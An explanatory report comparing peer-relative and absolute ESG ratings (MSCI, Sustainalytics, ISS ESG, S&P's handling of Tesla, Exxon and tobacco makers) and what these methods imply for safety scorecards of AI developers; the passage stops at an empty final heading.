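# Peer-Relative and Absolute Scoring: What ESG Ratings Show About Rating AI Developers

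## What a rating compares a company with

An environmental, social and governance (ESG) rating is a grade or score for a company on matters such as pollution, working conditions and the independence of its board. Specialist firms produce these ratings, mainly for investors. Some results look perverse, such as when a cigarette maker outscores a maker of electric cars. The usual explanation, which is partly right, is that raters compare a company with others in its own industry, so a cigarette maker only has to beat other cigarette makers. Raters also make two other decisions, either of which can give a harmful company a good grade without any comparison to peers. Anyone who rates AI developers (the companies that build advanced AI models) on safety faces the same decisions. A top grade could mean that a developer is safe enough, or just that its competitors are worse.

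### Who makes ESG ratings, and for whom

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) defines an ESG rating as an opinion, a score, or both, about a company's environmental, social and human rights, or governance characteristics, or about its exposure to risks or its impact in those areas. The rater must have an established methodology and a defined set of ranking categories. The result is an ESG opinion if an analyst takes a direct part in the assessment, and an ESG score if it comes from a statistical model with no substantial input from an analyst.

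*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Koelbel and Rigobon, 2020) dates the earliest ESG rating agency, Vigeo Eiris, to 1983 in France, with Kinder, Lydenberg & Domini (KLD) following in the United States five years later. Their early customers were a specialised group that included faith-based organisations. As the market grew, the big financial data companies entered it by buying agencies. MSCI, whose main business is stock-market indexes, acquired KLD in 2010, and Moody's acquired Vigeo Eiris in 2019.

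By August 2022, MSCI was rating 8,500 companies with a little over 200 analysts, and its competitor Sustainalytics was rating more than 13,000 with about the same number, according to *ESG Ratings* (Larcker, Pomorski and colleagues, 2022). Rating formats vary. MSCI gives letters from AAA to CCC, like a credit rating, while ISS ESG gives school grades from A+ to D-. Other raters publish percentiles from 1 to 100, where 100 means either high quality or high risk, depending on the rater.

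Investors are the main users of ESG ratings. Some want to avoid owning companies whose products or conduct they object to, and fund managers use the ratings to build investment products for them. Others think that ESG problems will eventually cost a company money and want advance warning. Larcker and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of investment professionals used outside ESG ratings. Companies also use the ratings to support their claims of doing good. Berg and colleagues describe a market in which investors pay for ESG ratings, whereas rated companies pay for credit ratings. The EU regulation also recognises a model in which companies buy ratings of themselves.

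### Grading on a curve and grading against a pass mark

Suppose a teacher has twenty students and gives an A to the top four, whatever their marks. In a weak year, a student with 48 out of 100 comes fourth and gets an A. The next year's class is much better, and a student who hands in the same paper comes fifteenth and gets a C. If a second teacher sets a pass mark of 60, the paper fails in both years, and all twenty students could pass, or none.

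The first teacher's grades are peer-relative: their value depends on how the others in the same group perform. The second teacher's are absolute, meaning that the standard does not move when other people get better or worse. There is a simple way to tell which kind of rating one is looking at. Hold one company's conduct still and imagine that all the others improve. If its grade falls, the rating is peer-relative. (An absolute rating need not be a strict one. A pass mark of 10 is absolute too.)

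Educational testing has had names for this distinction since the 1960s. *Popham on the Types of Test* explains that in norm-referenced measurement, teachers interpret a student's result by comparing it with the results of a norm group, students who took the same exam earlier. The alternative is criterion-referenced measurement, a term the psychologist Robert Glaser made famous in a 1963 article. According to ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement*, Glaser had tested trainee bomber crews during the Second World War with methods aimed mainly at comparing the trainees with one another. But a commander needs to know whether a crew can do the job, and even the best crew in a bad intake may not be able to.

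Glaser's article defined criterion-referenced measures as ones that "depend on an absolute standard of quality" (quoted in Livingston, 1980, *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*). Glaser mainly had in mind a continuum from no proficiency to perfect performance, with a description of what a person can do at each point. A score locates the student on that continuum without reference to anyone else. Many people have since taken the "criterion" to mean a cut-off score, the lowest score that counts as acceptable, but this was not Glaser's main idea.

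Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, traced how the meaning of "criterion" changed. Glaser told Glass that the word came from older work on psychological tests, where the criterion was the real behaviour that a test should predict, such as an employee's speed and accuracy at a cash register. But in 1962 Robert Mager had published a popular guide to writing teaching objectives, in which he told teachers to state a minimum performance for each one, such as labelling at least 40 bones on a skeleton. In 1969 Popham and Husek combined the two ideas in the phrase "criterion, i.e., performance standard". By 1976, four of the five papers at a symposium on criterion-referenced testing were mostly about the mathematics of cut-offs. Livingston, looking back over the same decade, said the field had several different answers to the same technical questions because it had no single agreed definition.

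Glass held that nobody could set cut-offs other than arbitrarily. One expert told Glass that he always required two-thirds of the items correct because he was a sort of "liberal guy", while another insisted on 90%. Such a percentage means little unless one knows how hard the items are. Glass compared two reading-test items that both checked whether second-grade pupils could recognise the "ir" spelling. When the word was "girl", 88% of pupils got it right, but when it was "firm", only 56% did. Requiring eight out of ten correct would therefore be a harder standard to meet with items like "firm" than with items like "girl".

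This also applies to companies. "Meets 80% of our criteria" is formally an absolute standard, but it could be demanding or trivial depending on the criteria. Glass's objection is much weaker against Glaser's original idea, a scale with a description at each level, because a reader can judge the description. Someone who has to decide whether a company is acceptable will still need a cut-off, and will have to argue for it separately. Glass himself used a norm group's results to show that the two items differed in difficulty, and even people who want a fixed standard often learn how demanding it is by seeing how others do on it.

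### Reference, object and scope

The reference is what a rater compares a company with. It can be the company's peers or a fixed standard. Investors call the peer version best-in-class, which means choosing or grading companies by their position within their own industry, whatever that industry does. A best-in-class fund can therefore hold the top-rated oil companies.

Larcker and colleagues describe a tradeoff between industry-relative and absolute ratings. Industry-relative ratings let an investor identify an energy company that carries more environmental risk than its peers, but they don't allow comparisons between industries, and a company's grade depends heavily on which industry the rater puts it in. Absolute ratings allow comparisons across industries, but they systematically give whole lines of business higher or lower grades, which may or may not be a fault depending on what the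 investor wants to know.

Peers can also affect a company's rating through the way raters handle missing data. Companies do not report much of the information that raters want, so raters have to fill the gaps. Larcker and colleagues report that MSCI appears to assume that a company with missing data performs at its industry's average, whereas the index company FTSE Russell assumes the worst. Under MSCI's approach, part of the company's score therefore reflects its peers' performance.

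The object of a rating is what it measures. An ESG rating can measure the harm or good that a company does to the world, or the financial risk that social and environmental problems pose to the company. These can give opposite results. A factory that poisons a river in a country with no law against it does great harm but may face very little financial risk. A ski resort that is running out of snow is the opposite case. Larcker and colleagues think that most individual investors have harm in mind, while most raters measure financial risk. They cite a *Bloomberg Businessweek* interview in which MSCI's chief executive conceded that ordinary investors do not know this ("No, they for sure don't understand that"). MSCI defends its method as the most financially relevant one for the companies it rates. That is a fair answer for investors who care only about returns, but it doesn't help those who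 thought the rating measured a company's effect on the planet.

Finally, a rating's scope may include only how a company operates or also what it sells. This choice hardly matters for a bank's office buildings, but it largely determines how a cigarette maker scores, because most of the harm comes from customers using the product as intended.

Public argument tends to treat these choices as one. In May 2022 the S&P 500 ESG Index, a stock index for sustainable investing, dropped the electric-car maker Tesla and kept the oil company ExxonMobil. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called ESG ratings "a scam". Tom Lyon, a business economist, explains the reasons in the University of Michigan's *How a sustainability index can keep Exxon but drop Tesla*. One is the reference group. Raters typically compare oil companies with each other, and Exxon does fairly well in that group on many measures,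 though it would look terrible beside Apple on total greenhouse gas emissions. Another is scope. Lyon says the ratings count a company's direct emissions but not those from the use of its products, so Exxon isn't penalized for the fuel its customers burn and Tesla gets less credit than it might.

S&P also had reasons unrelated to oil. It pointed to claims that workers at one of Tesla's factories faced racial discrimination and bad conditions, and to the way Tesla had dealt with federal investigators looking into the safety of its cars. Someone who cares about those things could defend the decision on Tesla and still object to the one on Exxon.

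So switching to a fixed scale would not have settled the matter. The table below shows four ways to rate an imaginary cigarette maker. The last row is the rating most critics seem to want, and each other row differs from it in one choice.

| Reference | Object | Scope | Do smokers' deaths lower the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers | Harm to the world | Operations and products | Only if its products kill more people than other cigarette makers' do |
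| Fixed standard | Financial risk to the company | Operations and products | Only as far as lawsuits, taxes or bans threaten its profits |
| Fixed standard | Harm to the world | Operations only | No |
| Fixed standard | Harm to the world | Operations and products | Yes |

The second and third ratings are absolute, and a cigarette maker could do well on both. To do well on the third, it would need clean factories and decent working conditions.

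There is some evidence on how much the choice of contents matters. Berg and colleagues compared six raters' scores for the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two raters averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, against about 0.99 for credit ratings. To find the sources of disagreement, they sorted 709 indicators into 65 categories. Most of the disagreement came from raters measuring the same thing in different ways, such as judging labour practices by staff turnover or by the number of court cases. Differences in what raters counted at all were a close second, and differences in weights mattered little. The study did not treat the reference as a separate source of disagreement, so it cannot show how much of the gap comes from peer comparison. It does suggest that raters would still disagree a good deal if they all moved to a fixed scale.

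Since 2 July 2026, an EU regulation has required raters to publish whether a rating is "expressed in absolute or relative value" (its reference) and whether it assesses risks to the company, impacts on the world, or both (its object). The requirements are weaker on scope. Raters must list the topics that a rating covers, but the regulation's list of disclosures has no separate item for whether the company's products count. The regulation also doesn't dictate rating methods, so a rater may still score companies relative to their peers as long as it discloses this. The transitional period for raters already in business ended on 2 November 2026, according to *ESG Rating Providers* from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises them.

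### AI developer scorecards

An AI developer scorecard is a published comparison that grades AI companies on their safety practices or on safety outcomes. The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, is one example. The choice of comparison matters more here than for ESG ratings, because an investor who distrusts a grade within the oil industry can look at companies outside it, whereas a scorecard of AI developers covers a handful of companies in a single industry. If all of them fall short of what safety requires, grading on a curve will still give one of them the top grade. A scorecard could also give a developer high marks for careful testing and good security without assessing whether anyone should build the model, much as an ESG rater could give a cigarette factory a good score for its energy use. Readers may have to work out for themselves what a scorecard compares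 companies with and what it leaves out. The EU's disclosure rules for ESG ratings exempt nonprofits that publish ratings free of charge and for non-commercial purposes, so they would not apply to a scorecard published on those terms even if it counted as an ESG rating.

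## How a peer-relative ESG score is calculated

MSCI publishes most of the arithmetic it uses to turn a company's first scores into a final letter rating. Most of the comparison with peers comes at the end. Until then, MSCI scores companies on something close to a common scale, and an oil company tends to do worse than a software company because its business carries more risk. The last calculation removes most of that difference.

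The steps below follow MSCI's *ESG Ratings Methodology* (2024), which describes version 4.3 of the model. Version 5.0 replaced it on 23 March 2026. MSCI's *ESG Ratings Model History* (2026) lists changes in the new version to how MSCI scores performance data, environmental targets and controversies, among other things, but no change to the two main formulas below.

### From exposure to a raw score

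MSCI first selects two to seven issues to score for each industry from its list of 27 environmental and social "key issues", such as carbon emissions, toxic waste, and workers' health and safety. It looks for issues on which the industry does unusually large damage. It typically proposes adding an issue when the industry's average exposure is at least 5 out of 10 and in the top fifth of 163 sub-industries. It also scores every company on governance.

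A company gets an exposure score from 0 to 10 on each key issue for how much of the risk its business carries. The score depends mainly on what the company does and where. For example, the average death rate is 0.45 per 1,000 employees in underground coal mines and 0.13 in surface mines, so a company that mines underground has higher exposure on health and safety. On some issues, location can raise or lower the score by up to half.

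The management score, also from 0 to 10, is for how well the company handles that risk. Analysts look at its policies, its programmes and its track record. Under version 4.3 they then took off up to 5 points for controversies such as spills or safety fines. Some peer comparison already happens at this step. MSCI scores a company's injury rates against those of its industry, with 10 for the best performance and 0 for the worst. A company that doesn't publish its injury rates gets a 3. (This is a little harsher than the industry average that Larcker and colleagues described, although MSCI still uses industry averages to estimate some missing figures.)

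MSCI then combines the two scores:

key issue score = 7 − (max(exposure, 2) − management)

The result is limited to between 0 and 10 and rounded to one decimal place. A company whose management score equals its exposure score gets a 7, provided its exposure is at least 2. Each extra point of exposure requires an extra point of management to keep that score. The "max" means that any exposure below 2 counts as 2, so a company with no exposure and no management gets a 5 rather than a 7 earned solely by having no exposure.

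Key issues that concern opportunities, such as clean technology, have a different formula. If a company's exposure to the opportunity is 10, its key issue score equals its management score. If its exposure is 0, the score is the average of its management score and 5, since the opportunity hardly matters to that company.

Finally, MSCI takes a weighted average of all the key issue scores and the governance score. Each environmental or social issue usually makes up 5% to 30% of the total, and governance at least 33%. An issue weighs more the more the industry contributes to the damage and the sooner MSCI expects the consequences. An issue with a large contribution and consequences within two years weighs three times as much as one with a small contribution and consequences five or more years away. MSCI calls the result the Weighted Average Key Issue Score, which this report shortens to "raw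 score".

Raw scores are only roughly comparable between industries, because MSCI scores companies in each industry on a somewhat different set of issues. But MSCI ranks business activities from every industry together when it sets exposure, so an oil company's raw score still reflects that drilling for oil is riskier than writing software.

### Rescaling against the industry

MSCI sorts companies into rating industries. Tobacco companies have one to themselves, while coal producers share theirs with aluminium and copper companies. For each industry MSCI picks a minimum and a maximum benchmark. The minimum normally lies somewhere between the lowest raw score in the industry and the 5th percentile, and the maximum between the 95th percentile and the highest score. Each company's industry-adjusted score is then its position between the two:

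industry-adjusted score = 10 × (raw score − industry minimum) / (industry maximum − industry minimum)

Companies at or below the minimum get 0, and those at or above the maximum get 10. MSCI divides this scale into seven equal bands, one for each letter rating.

| Industry-adjusted score (rounded) | Letter | MSCI's category |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.43 | CCC | Laggard |
| 1.43 to 2.86 | B | Laggard |
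| 2.86 to 4.29 | BB | Average |
| 4.29 to 5.71 | BBB | Average |
| 5.71 to 7.14 | A | Average |
| 7.14 to 8.57 | AA | Leader |
| 8.57 to 10 | AAA | Leader |

MSCI says in its methodology that its letter ratings are "not absolute" and that readers should interpret them relative to a company's industry peers.

An invented example shows how much this step can change the result. An oil firm has high exposure and manages it fairly well, while a software firm has low exposure and does very little about it. For simplicity, each firm's scores on its other key issues and on governance are the same as its key issue score shown, so its raw score is also that number.

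| | Oil firm | Software firm |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 9 | 2 |
| Management | 6 | 1 |
| Raw score | 7 − (9 − 6) = 4 | 7 − (2 − 1) = 6 |
| Industry minimum and maximum | 1 and 6 | 4 and 9 |
| Industry-adjusted score | 10 × (4 − 1) / 5 = 6.0 | 10 × (6 − 4) / 5 = 4.0 |
| Letter | A | BB |

The rescaling turns the software firm's two-point lead into a two-point deficit. The final order has some meaning, since the oil firm does make much more effort. But the raw scores already included that effort, and the oil firm still scored lower because its business is so much riskier.

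The riskiness of the industry cancels out in the formula. Suppose every company in the invented oil industry has an exposure score of 9. The minimum of 1 then corresponds to a management score of 3, and the maximum of 6 to a management score of 8. The oil firm's management score of 6 is three-fifths of the way from 3 to 8, hence the 6.0. Now suppose that the whole industry becomes less dangerous and every company's exposure drops to 7. All the raw scores rise by 2, but so do the minimum and the maximum, and the oil firm still gets 6.0. When all companies in an industry have the same exposure, the rescaling comes down to

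industry-adjusted score = 10 × (management − lowest management) / (highest management − lowest management)

with no exposure in it at all. (This ignores some limits that MSCI puts on the benchmarks.) Exposure still counts when companies in the same industry differ in it, so an oil company that drills in safer places than its competitors gets some credit.

The rating also fails the test for an absolute standard. If the oil firm's raw score stays at 4 while its competitors improve until the industry's scores range from 3 to 8, the firm's industry-adjusted score falls from 6.0 to 2.0 and its letter rating falls from A to B, although it has done nothing differently.

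The benchmarks follow changes in an industry with a delay, because MSCI holds them fixed between reviews. It reviews them at least once a year, and resets them early if an industry's average or either end of its range has moved by 0.2 or more, as it did for tobacco in August 2023. When choosing new benchmarks, MSCI tries to avoid many rating changes in the same direction. If its simulations show a ratio of upgrades to downgrades outside 0.7 to 1.3, it may look for benchmarks further in from the ends of the range. If an industry became much safer as a whole, its letter ratings would therefore show little of that improvement.

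MSCI noticed that newly added companies can have the opposite effect. They often disclose little, so they could lower an industry's minimum, which would raise everyone else's ratings. Where this is a problem, MSCI excludes companies with less than two years of ratings when setting the minimum.

Letters also change when MSCI revises its method. In slides for a February 2026 webinar, MSCI (2026) estimated that switching to version 5.0 would change the letters of about 37% of companies. About 26 of those 37 percentage points came from changes to the model, and the rest from new data. The update also added a buffer, so a company now keeps its letter until its score is 0.1 past the boundary.

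### The absolute parts

Governance is the largest part of the model that does not depend on industry peers. Every company starts with 10 points and loses some for each weakness that MSCI finds, such as having no policy for reclaiming executives' bonuses. If a company doesn't disclose whether it has a given policy, MSCI assumes that it has none. MSCI switched to this absolute scale in 2015. Before then, it ranked companies against their peers on corporate governance and scored them by decile. It still judges chief executives' pay against a peer group, and it set the zero point at about the level of the worst 0.5% of all the companies it covers.

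Another absolute element is the cap on scores for companies with very high exposure. Under the key issue formula, a company with an exposure of 9 can score at most 8, and one with an exposure of 10 at most 7, even with perfect management. MSCI reasons that some risk remains whatever the company does, which seems right for businesses like oil drilling.

But governance and the cap both affect the raw score, which MSCI then rescales. If every company in an industry has an exposure of 10 on all its issues, the cap limits their scores on those issues to 7, but the best company can still get a 10 after rescaling. Similarly, if every board in an industry is weak, that doesn't lower the industry's final letter ratings.

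When MSCI rescales scores, it never sets an industry's maximum below 6 or its minimum above 4. Suppose the raw scores in the invented oil industry ran only from 2 to 5. The oil firm would get 6.7, an A, if the maximum were set at 5, but with the maximum at 6 it gets 5.0, a BBB. The best company in the industry gets only 7.5, an AA. A uniformly poor industry may therefore have no AAA company, but it can still have a leader, because MSCI also calls AA companies leaders.

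To receive the top grade, AAA, a company must also meet a minimum standard of corporate governance and cannot be directly involved in an ongoing controversy of the worst kind, according to MSCI's definitions of its rating symbols (2026). Good scores elsewhere cannot make up for failing either requirement. A committee can also change a company's score in certain predefined cases, a practice that critics challenged in 2026.

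A subscriber can undo the rescaling because MSCI's company reports give each industry's minimum and maximum. In an industry that runs from 1 to 6, the oil firm's 6.0 converts to a raw score of 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4. This doesn't work for companies that score exactly 0 or 10, since a 10 could stand for any raw score at or above the maximum. In a reply to its critics, MSCI (2026) notes that its scores for 9,052 companies have spikes at 0 and 10 for this reason. People who see only the letter rating cannot recover the raw score.

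### Tesla, Exxon and the S&P 500 ESG Index

S&P Dow Jones Indices builds its S&P 500 ESG Index from its own ESG scores instead of MSCI's, but it also compares companies with their peers. Dorn, Sánchez and Rowton (2022), in *The S&P 500 ESG Index*, explain how. S&P adjusts the scores within each industry and then selects companies in three steps:

1. It excludes companies in certain businesses, whatever their scores. These include tobacco producers, several kinds of weapons makers, and companies that get more than 5% of their revenue from coal for power stations or at least 5% from oil sands. It also excludes companies that break the United Nations' principles for business conduct.
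2. It excludes any company whose score is in the bottom quarter of its industry group worldwide.
3. Within each industry group, it works down the ranking of the remaining companies until it has about 75% of the group's market value.

In the spring of 2022, these rules excluded 196 of the S&P 500's members. Fifty were in the bottom quarter of their group, and another 109 were eligible but ranked too low to fall within the 75%. The tobacco rule applied to four companies and the oil sands rule to none.

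S&P designed the index to give each industry group about the same share as in the ordinary S&P 500, because this has historically produced similar returns for similar risk. The index will therefore contain oil companies unless S&P excludes their line of business from it outright.

Tesla joined the S&P 500 in December 2020. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2020) warned at the time that the S&P 500 ESG Index considers more than absolute performance, and that a company "also needs to rate well relative to its peers". Tesla joined the ESG index in May 2021. *Tesla's Standing in the S&P 500 ESG Index* (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2021) said that the index's methodology could explain Tesla's inclusion as much as the company's own improvement could.

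A year later, on 2 May 2022, Tesla lost its place in the S&P 500 ESG Index under this methodology. Fox Business' *Tesla removed from S&P 500's ESG index; Musk responds* reports that Tesla's score had stayed "fairly stable" but was now in the bottom quarter of its industry group. ETF Trends quotes S&P's explanation that the average score in the automobiles and components group had risen, which pushed Tesla down the ranking.

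*S&P Drops Tesla From S&P 500 ESG Index* reports that S&P also said Tesla's score was held down because the company had not published a strategy for moving to low-carbon operations or a code of business conduct. The claims about discrimination and working conditions, which also lowered its score, concerned its factory in Fremont, California, and the federal safety investigation concerned cars with its Autopilot driver-assistance system. Margaret Dorn, who runs S&P's ESG indices for North America, said that investors can't take a company's mission statement at face value and have to look at its practices. CleanTechnica's *In A Parallel Universe, Oil Companies Included In S&P 500 ESG Index* (2022) countered that Tesla had just released an impact report, and raised the possibility that Dorn had missed it.

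Those may be good reasons for a low score, but Tesla entered the index one year and fell out the next on roughly the same score because its peers had improved. If S&P had used a fixed cut-off low enough to admit Tesla in 2021, Tesla would probably have stayed in, while a stricter cut-off would have kept it out from the start.

As Fortune (2022) pointed out, S&P's statement gave no reason for keeping Exxon in the index, even though Massachusetts and New York were investigating what the company had told investors and the public about climate change. Under the index rules, Exxon only had to avoid the bottom quarter of energy companies and rank high enough among those left, so it was not compared with Tesla. Elon Musk had complained about a top-ten list that included Exxon, but an S&P representative told Reuters that the list probably showed the index's ten largest members by market value.

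In May 2023 Tesla returned to the S&P 500 ESG Index and Exxon dropped out, while Chevron, another oil company, came in. According to ESG News' *Tesla Returns to S&P 500 ESG Index after Adding More Environmental Disclosures*, S&P said that Tesla had done better on environmental factors, and mentioned new information about its climate risks and supply chain. Neither year's result showed which company was better for the planet. Anyone who had concluded from the 2022 result that Exxon was better would have had to reverse that judgment within a year, even though Tesla was still making electric cars and Exxon was still producing oil.

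Exxon was in the index partly because S&P compared it with its peers, and partly because S&P did not exclude all oil producers. S&P excluded every cigarette maker, however well it scored against its peers. It could have applied the same rule to oil producers, but it excluded only oil sands. Ranking companies within their industries cannot determine which products are unacceptable, so S&P made that decision separately.

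### MSCI's defence

MSCI defends its method as a measure of how well companies can withstand ESG problems. Its *ESG Industry Materiality Map* describes the aim as assessing companies' "long-term resilience" to these issues, and MSCI confirms in its 2026 definitions that it means financial risk to the company. On this reading, the oil firm's A means that it is better prepared than most oil companies for things like spills, lawsuits and carbon taxes. That is useful to an investor who has already decided how much to put into oil and now has to choose the companies.

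This is a better reason for measuring what MSCI measures than for comparing companies with their peers. An investor choosing between oil and software also wants to avoid financial losses, and a carbon tax could hit every oil company at once. MSCI's exposure scores include some of that shared risk, but the rescaling then removes it. The A and the BB in the example therefore don't show this investor which company is more likely to lose money. MSCI doesn't claim that they do, since it defines every letter relative to global industry peers.

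The exposure scores also contain more information about harm to the world than the defence suggests. MSCI bases them on the damage each kind of business does, such as the carbon that cement production emits per dollar of revenue. It treats this damage as a sign of financial risk, but someone who cares about the damage itself could learn more from the exposure scores than from the final letter. A rater can also measure financial risk without comparing companies with their peers, as MSCI's competitor Sustainalytics does by using a single scale for all industries.

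## How ESG raters score companies on a fixed scale

Sustainalytics and ISS ESG each use one scale for all industries. Sustainalytics measures financial risk to the company, while ISS ESG also counts the effects of what the company sells. For example, most of the big cigarette makers get a middling grade from Sustainalytics, but in 2021 none of the tobacco companies that ISS ESG rated met its standard.

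### Sustainalytics: the risk that is left over

Sustainalytics, which belongs to the financial data company Morningstar, starts with exposure and management, as MSCI does. It then adds up the risk that remains instead of rescaling scores within each industry. Sustainalytics' *ESG Risk Ratings* (2024) gives an example for a single issue at one company:

1. **Exposure.** Analysts score each narrow line of business from 2 to 10 on every issue that could substantially affect a company's value. They multiply this by the company's "beta", which is 1 for an average company in that line of business and higher for a more exposed one. Here the exposure is 6 × 1.35 = 8.1.
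2. **Manageable risk.** Sustainalytics decides how much of the risk companies in that business could do anything about, from 30% to 100%. Here it is 90%, so 7.3 points are manageable and 0.8 are not.
3. **Managed risk.** The company gets a management score for its policies, programmes, results and controversies. Here it is 31.9%, and 31.9% of 7.3 is 2.3.
4. **Unmanaged risk.** This is what remains: 8.1 − 2.3 = 5.8.

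The four steps come down to

unmanaged risk = exposure × (1 − manageable share × management score)

Sustainalytics rates a company by adding up its unmanaged risk on all issues, so a lower score is better. The scale starts at 0 and has no upper limit, but 95% of companies score below 50. Sustainalytics sorts the scores into five categories, from negligible to severe, and calls them absolute. A bank and an oil company both rated "high risk" should carry comparable amounts of unmanaged risk.

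In the example, 0.8 points would remain even with perfect management. An oil company cannot remove this unmanageable part by doing better than other oil companies.

Peers still have some influence on a company's score because Sustainalytics adjusts the betas to average 1 in each line of business. If all of a company's competitors became less exposed and it stayed the same, its beta would rise and its score would get worse, at least until Sustainalytics lowered the exposure score for the whole line of business at an annual review. Sustainalytics also needs data on peers to score some of its performance indicators.

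The more important limitation is that the rating measures financial risk to the rated company, not harm to the world. Sustainalytics used to assess controversies for both their impact and their risk, but its *ESG Risk Rating Methodology Update* (2025) announced that from September 2025 it would consider only their potential effect on the company's value.

### Did cigarette makers beat Tesla?

In June 2023, the Washington Free Beacon's *How Tobacco Companies Are Crushing ESG Ratings* reported that S&P Global had scored Philip Morris International 84 out of 100 and Tesla 37. Elon Musk responded that "ESG is the devil", and other articles repeated the scores, including Hetzner's *Elon Musk blasts ESG as 'the devil' after tobacco stocks beat Tesla* (2023). Cowboy State Daily's *Tesla Sells More Electric Cars Than Anyone* (2023) also reported Tesla's 37, along with a 42 for Altria, which sells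 Marlboro in the United States while Philip Morris International sells it elsewhere.

The numbers seem to be right, but S&P Global's *Use of Results* confirms that the score is relative to industry peers. The 84 therefore means that Philip Morris did very well for a tobacco company, and the 37 that Tesla did badly for a carmaker. Comparing Philip Morris's 84 with Altria's 42 makes more sense. According to sponsored content by an investment firm in the Jersey Evening Post, S&P itself defended the 84 as more useful for comparisons with other tobacco companies. (S&P also had a separate product that measured risk, the ESG Evaluation. S&P Global's *Philip Morris International Scored 60 On ESG Evaluation* (2021) is about that one.)

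The Free Beacon also reported that Sustainalytics rated Tesla worse than Altria. This would be a more serious matter, since Sustainalytics uses one scale for all industries. However, neither the Washington Free Beacon nor Cowboy State Daily, which repeated the claim, gave the two scores. It may have been true at the time. GRC World Forums quoted a Sustainalytics score of 28.5 for Tesla at some earlier date, close to what Altria got later. But by around April 2025 Tesla was clearly ahead, with 24.8 against Altria's 28.8, according to Sustainalytics' *Tesla, Inc* and Sustainalytics' *Altria Group, Inc*. The two pages also list some of each company's competitors:

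| Company | Main products | Unmanaged risk (lower is better) | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | Cars | 21.2 | Medium |
| Tesla | Electric cars | 24.8 | Medium |
| Japan Tobacco | Cigarettes | 27.2 | Medium |
| Philip Morris International | Cigarettes | 27.3 | Medium |
| Toyota | Cars | 28.0 | Medium |
| BYD | Electric and hybrid cars | 28.0 | Medium |
| Altria | Cigarettes | 28.8 | Medium |
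| British American Tobacco | Cigarettes | 30.5 | High |

The claim about Altria and Tesla does not hold for 2025, but two cigarette makers did score slightly better than BYD, one of the world's largest makers of electric cars. A gap of less than a point may not mean much. It matters more that a fixed scale put Tesla and three big cigarette makers in the same category, and that Altria scored better than over a third of the roughly 15,000 companies that Sustainalytics rated.

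The formula helps to explain this. Sustainalytics called Altria's management strong and Tesla's only average, which pulled their scores closer together. The exposure score for a line of business also cannot exceed 10 on any one issue, however many people the product kills, while every listed company starts with an exposure of 7 for corporate governance. But the main reason is probably that smokers' deaths count only as far as they cost the company money. Cigarette makers have stayed profitable for decades despite lawsuits and taxes, so a medium score may well be a fair estimate of their financial risk.

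*Indices insights* (2022), a paper by the asset manager Robeco, examined companies that some of the world's largest pension and sovereign wealth funds refuse to own. MSCI rated more than half of the tobacco producers among them average or better, and Sustainalytics rated more than half neutral or low risk. Robeco's own score, which includes the impact of products, gave all of them its lowest mark, −3. Robeco was promoting that score, and it cautions that the three scales aren't directly comparable. Still, Sustainalytics uses a fixed scale, so its mild ratings suggest that peer comparison isn't the whole problem.

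### ISS ESG: counting what a company sells

In March 2021 Euan Ker, an analyst at Aegon Asset Management, complained that rating agencies look at how a company operates and mostly ignore what it does. His example, reported in Financial Investigator's *Aegon AM* (2021), was the A that MSCI had given the cigarette maker Imperial Brands. Risk.net's *Ethical ratings stir debate over saints and sinners* reported the same grade. On MSCI's peer-relative scale, the A meant that Imperial managed ESG risks better than many of its peers. But Ker's complaint was about what the ratings cover, and it would apply equally to a fixed scale that left out products.

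ISS ESG replied on 23 March with *Can a tobacco firm really be sustainable?* (2021). In it, two of the firm's methodology experts accepted that the criticism may be valid for relative ratings that look only at risk management, but said ISS ESG's rating was different. The firm had given Imperial a C, too low for "Prime" status, its mark of good performance. None of the 16 tobacco companies it covered had it. The experts agreed that Imperial did as well as or better than most of its peers, for example on preventing deforestation. It missed Prime status because it did too little about its products' effects on health and had no strategy for moving to less harmful ones.

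ISS's *Corporate Rating Methodology and Research Process* (2026) describes how ISS currently rates companies. Analysts grade a company on about 100 indicators, from 1.00 (D-) to 4.00 (A+), against expectations that they draw largely from international standards. If they find no relevant information on an indicator, the company gets a 1 for it. To grade products, they look at the share of sales from products that help or obstruct 15 social and environmental objectives. This product assessment makes up 10% to 50% of the total grade. ISS also publishes each company's rank within its industry, but the rank doesn't change the grade.

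The pass mark for Prime status is C, C+ or B-, depending on how much risk and harm ISS associates with the industry. A company in a worse industry has to score higher, which is the reverse of grading on a curve. But ISS's choices are debatable, since integrated oil and gas companies need a B- while tobacco companies need only a C+, the same as producers of renewable electricity. Imperial's C in 2021 was only one grade below the C+ pass mark.

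Good conduct can also make up for harmful products, because the final grade is a weighted average. Suppose a cigarette maker gets the lowest grade, 1.00, for its products. If products have a weight of *w*, the average grade it needs on everything else to reach the C+ threshold of 2.25 is

required grade = (2.25 − *w*) / (1 − *w*)

The company needs 2.39 (a C+) if the weight is 10%, 2.79 (a B) if it is 30%, and 3.50 (an A) if it is 50%. None of the 16 companies managed this in 2021, but it is possible under the formula. An investor who thinks no cigarette maker should pass would have to exclude the product outright.

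### Dividing a company's impact by its share of a limit

ISS's pass marks are fixed, but they don't show whether the world can bear what a company does. Context-based metrics try to measure this. The sustainability researcher Mark McElroy developed a simple version in the 2000s:

score = company's actual impact / company's share of the limit

For harmful impacts, a score above 1 means the company uses more than its share. Suppose a factory is in a river basin where all users together can safely withdraw 100 million cubic metres of water a year. If the factory's share is 2%, or 2 million cubic metres, and it withdraws 3 million, it scores 3 / 2 = 1.5. It still takes too much even if it is the most efficient factory in its industry and its competitors score 2 or 3. If its competitors improve, its score stays at 1.5.

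This requires data on the company's impact, a limit that scientists can estimate, and a rule for dividing up that limit, which is the hardest part. If the factory provides 1% of the region's jobs but 3% of its economic output, its share is 1 million cubic metres when water is allocated by jobs and 3 million when it is allocated by output. The factory scores 3.0 or 1.0, so the choice of rule decides whether it passes. If every company picks the rule that suits it best, all of them can pass even when their combined use exceeds the limit.

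Companies have made little use of ecological limits so far. Bjørn and colleagues (2017), in *Is Earth recognized as a finite system in corporate responsibility reporting?*, searched about 40,000 company reports and found that only about 5% of companies mentioned such limits at all. The method also doesn't make sense for some harms. A cigarette maker has no definable fair share of lung cancer deaths, except perhaps zero, and the formula can't divide by zero.

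### Putting a price on harm

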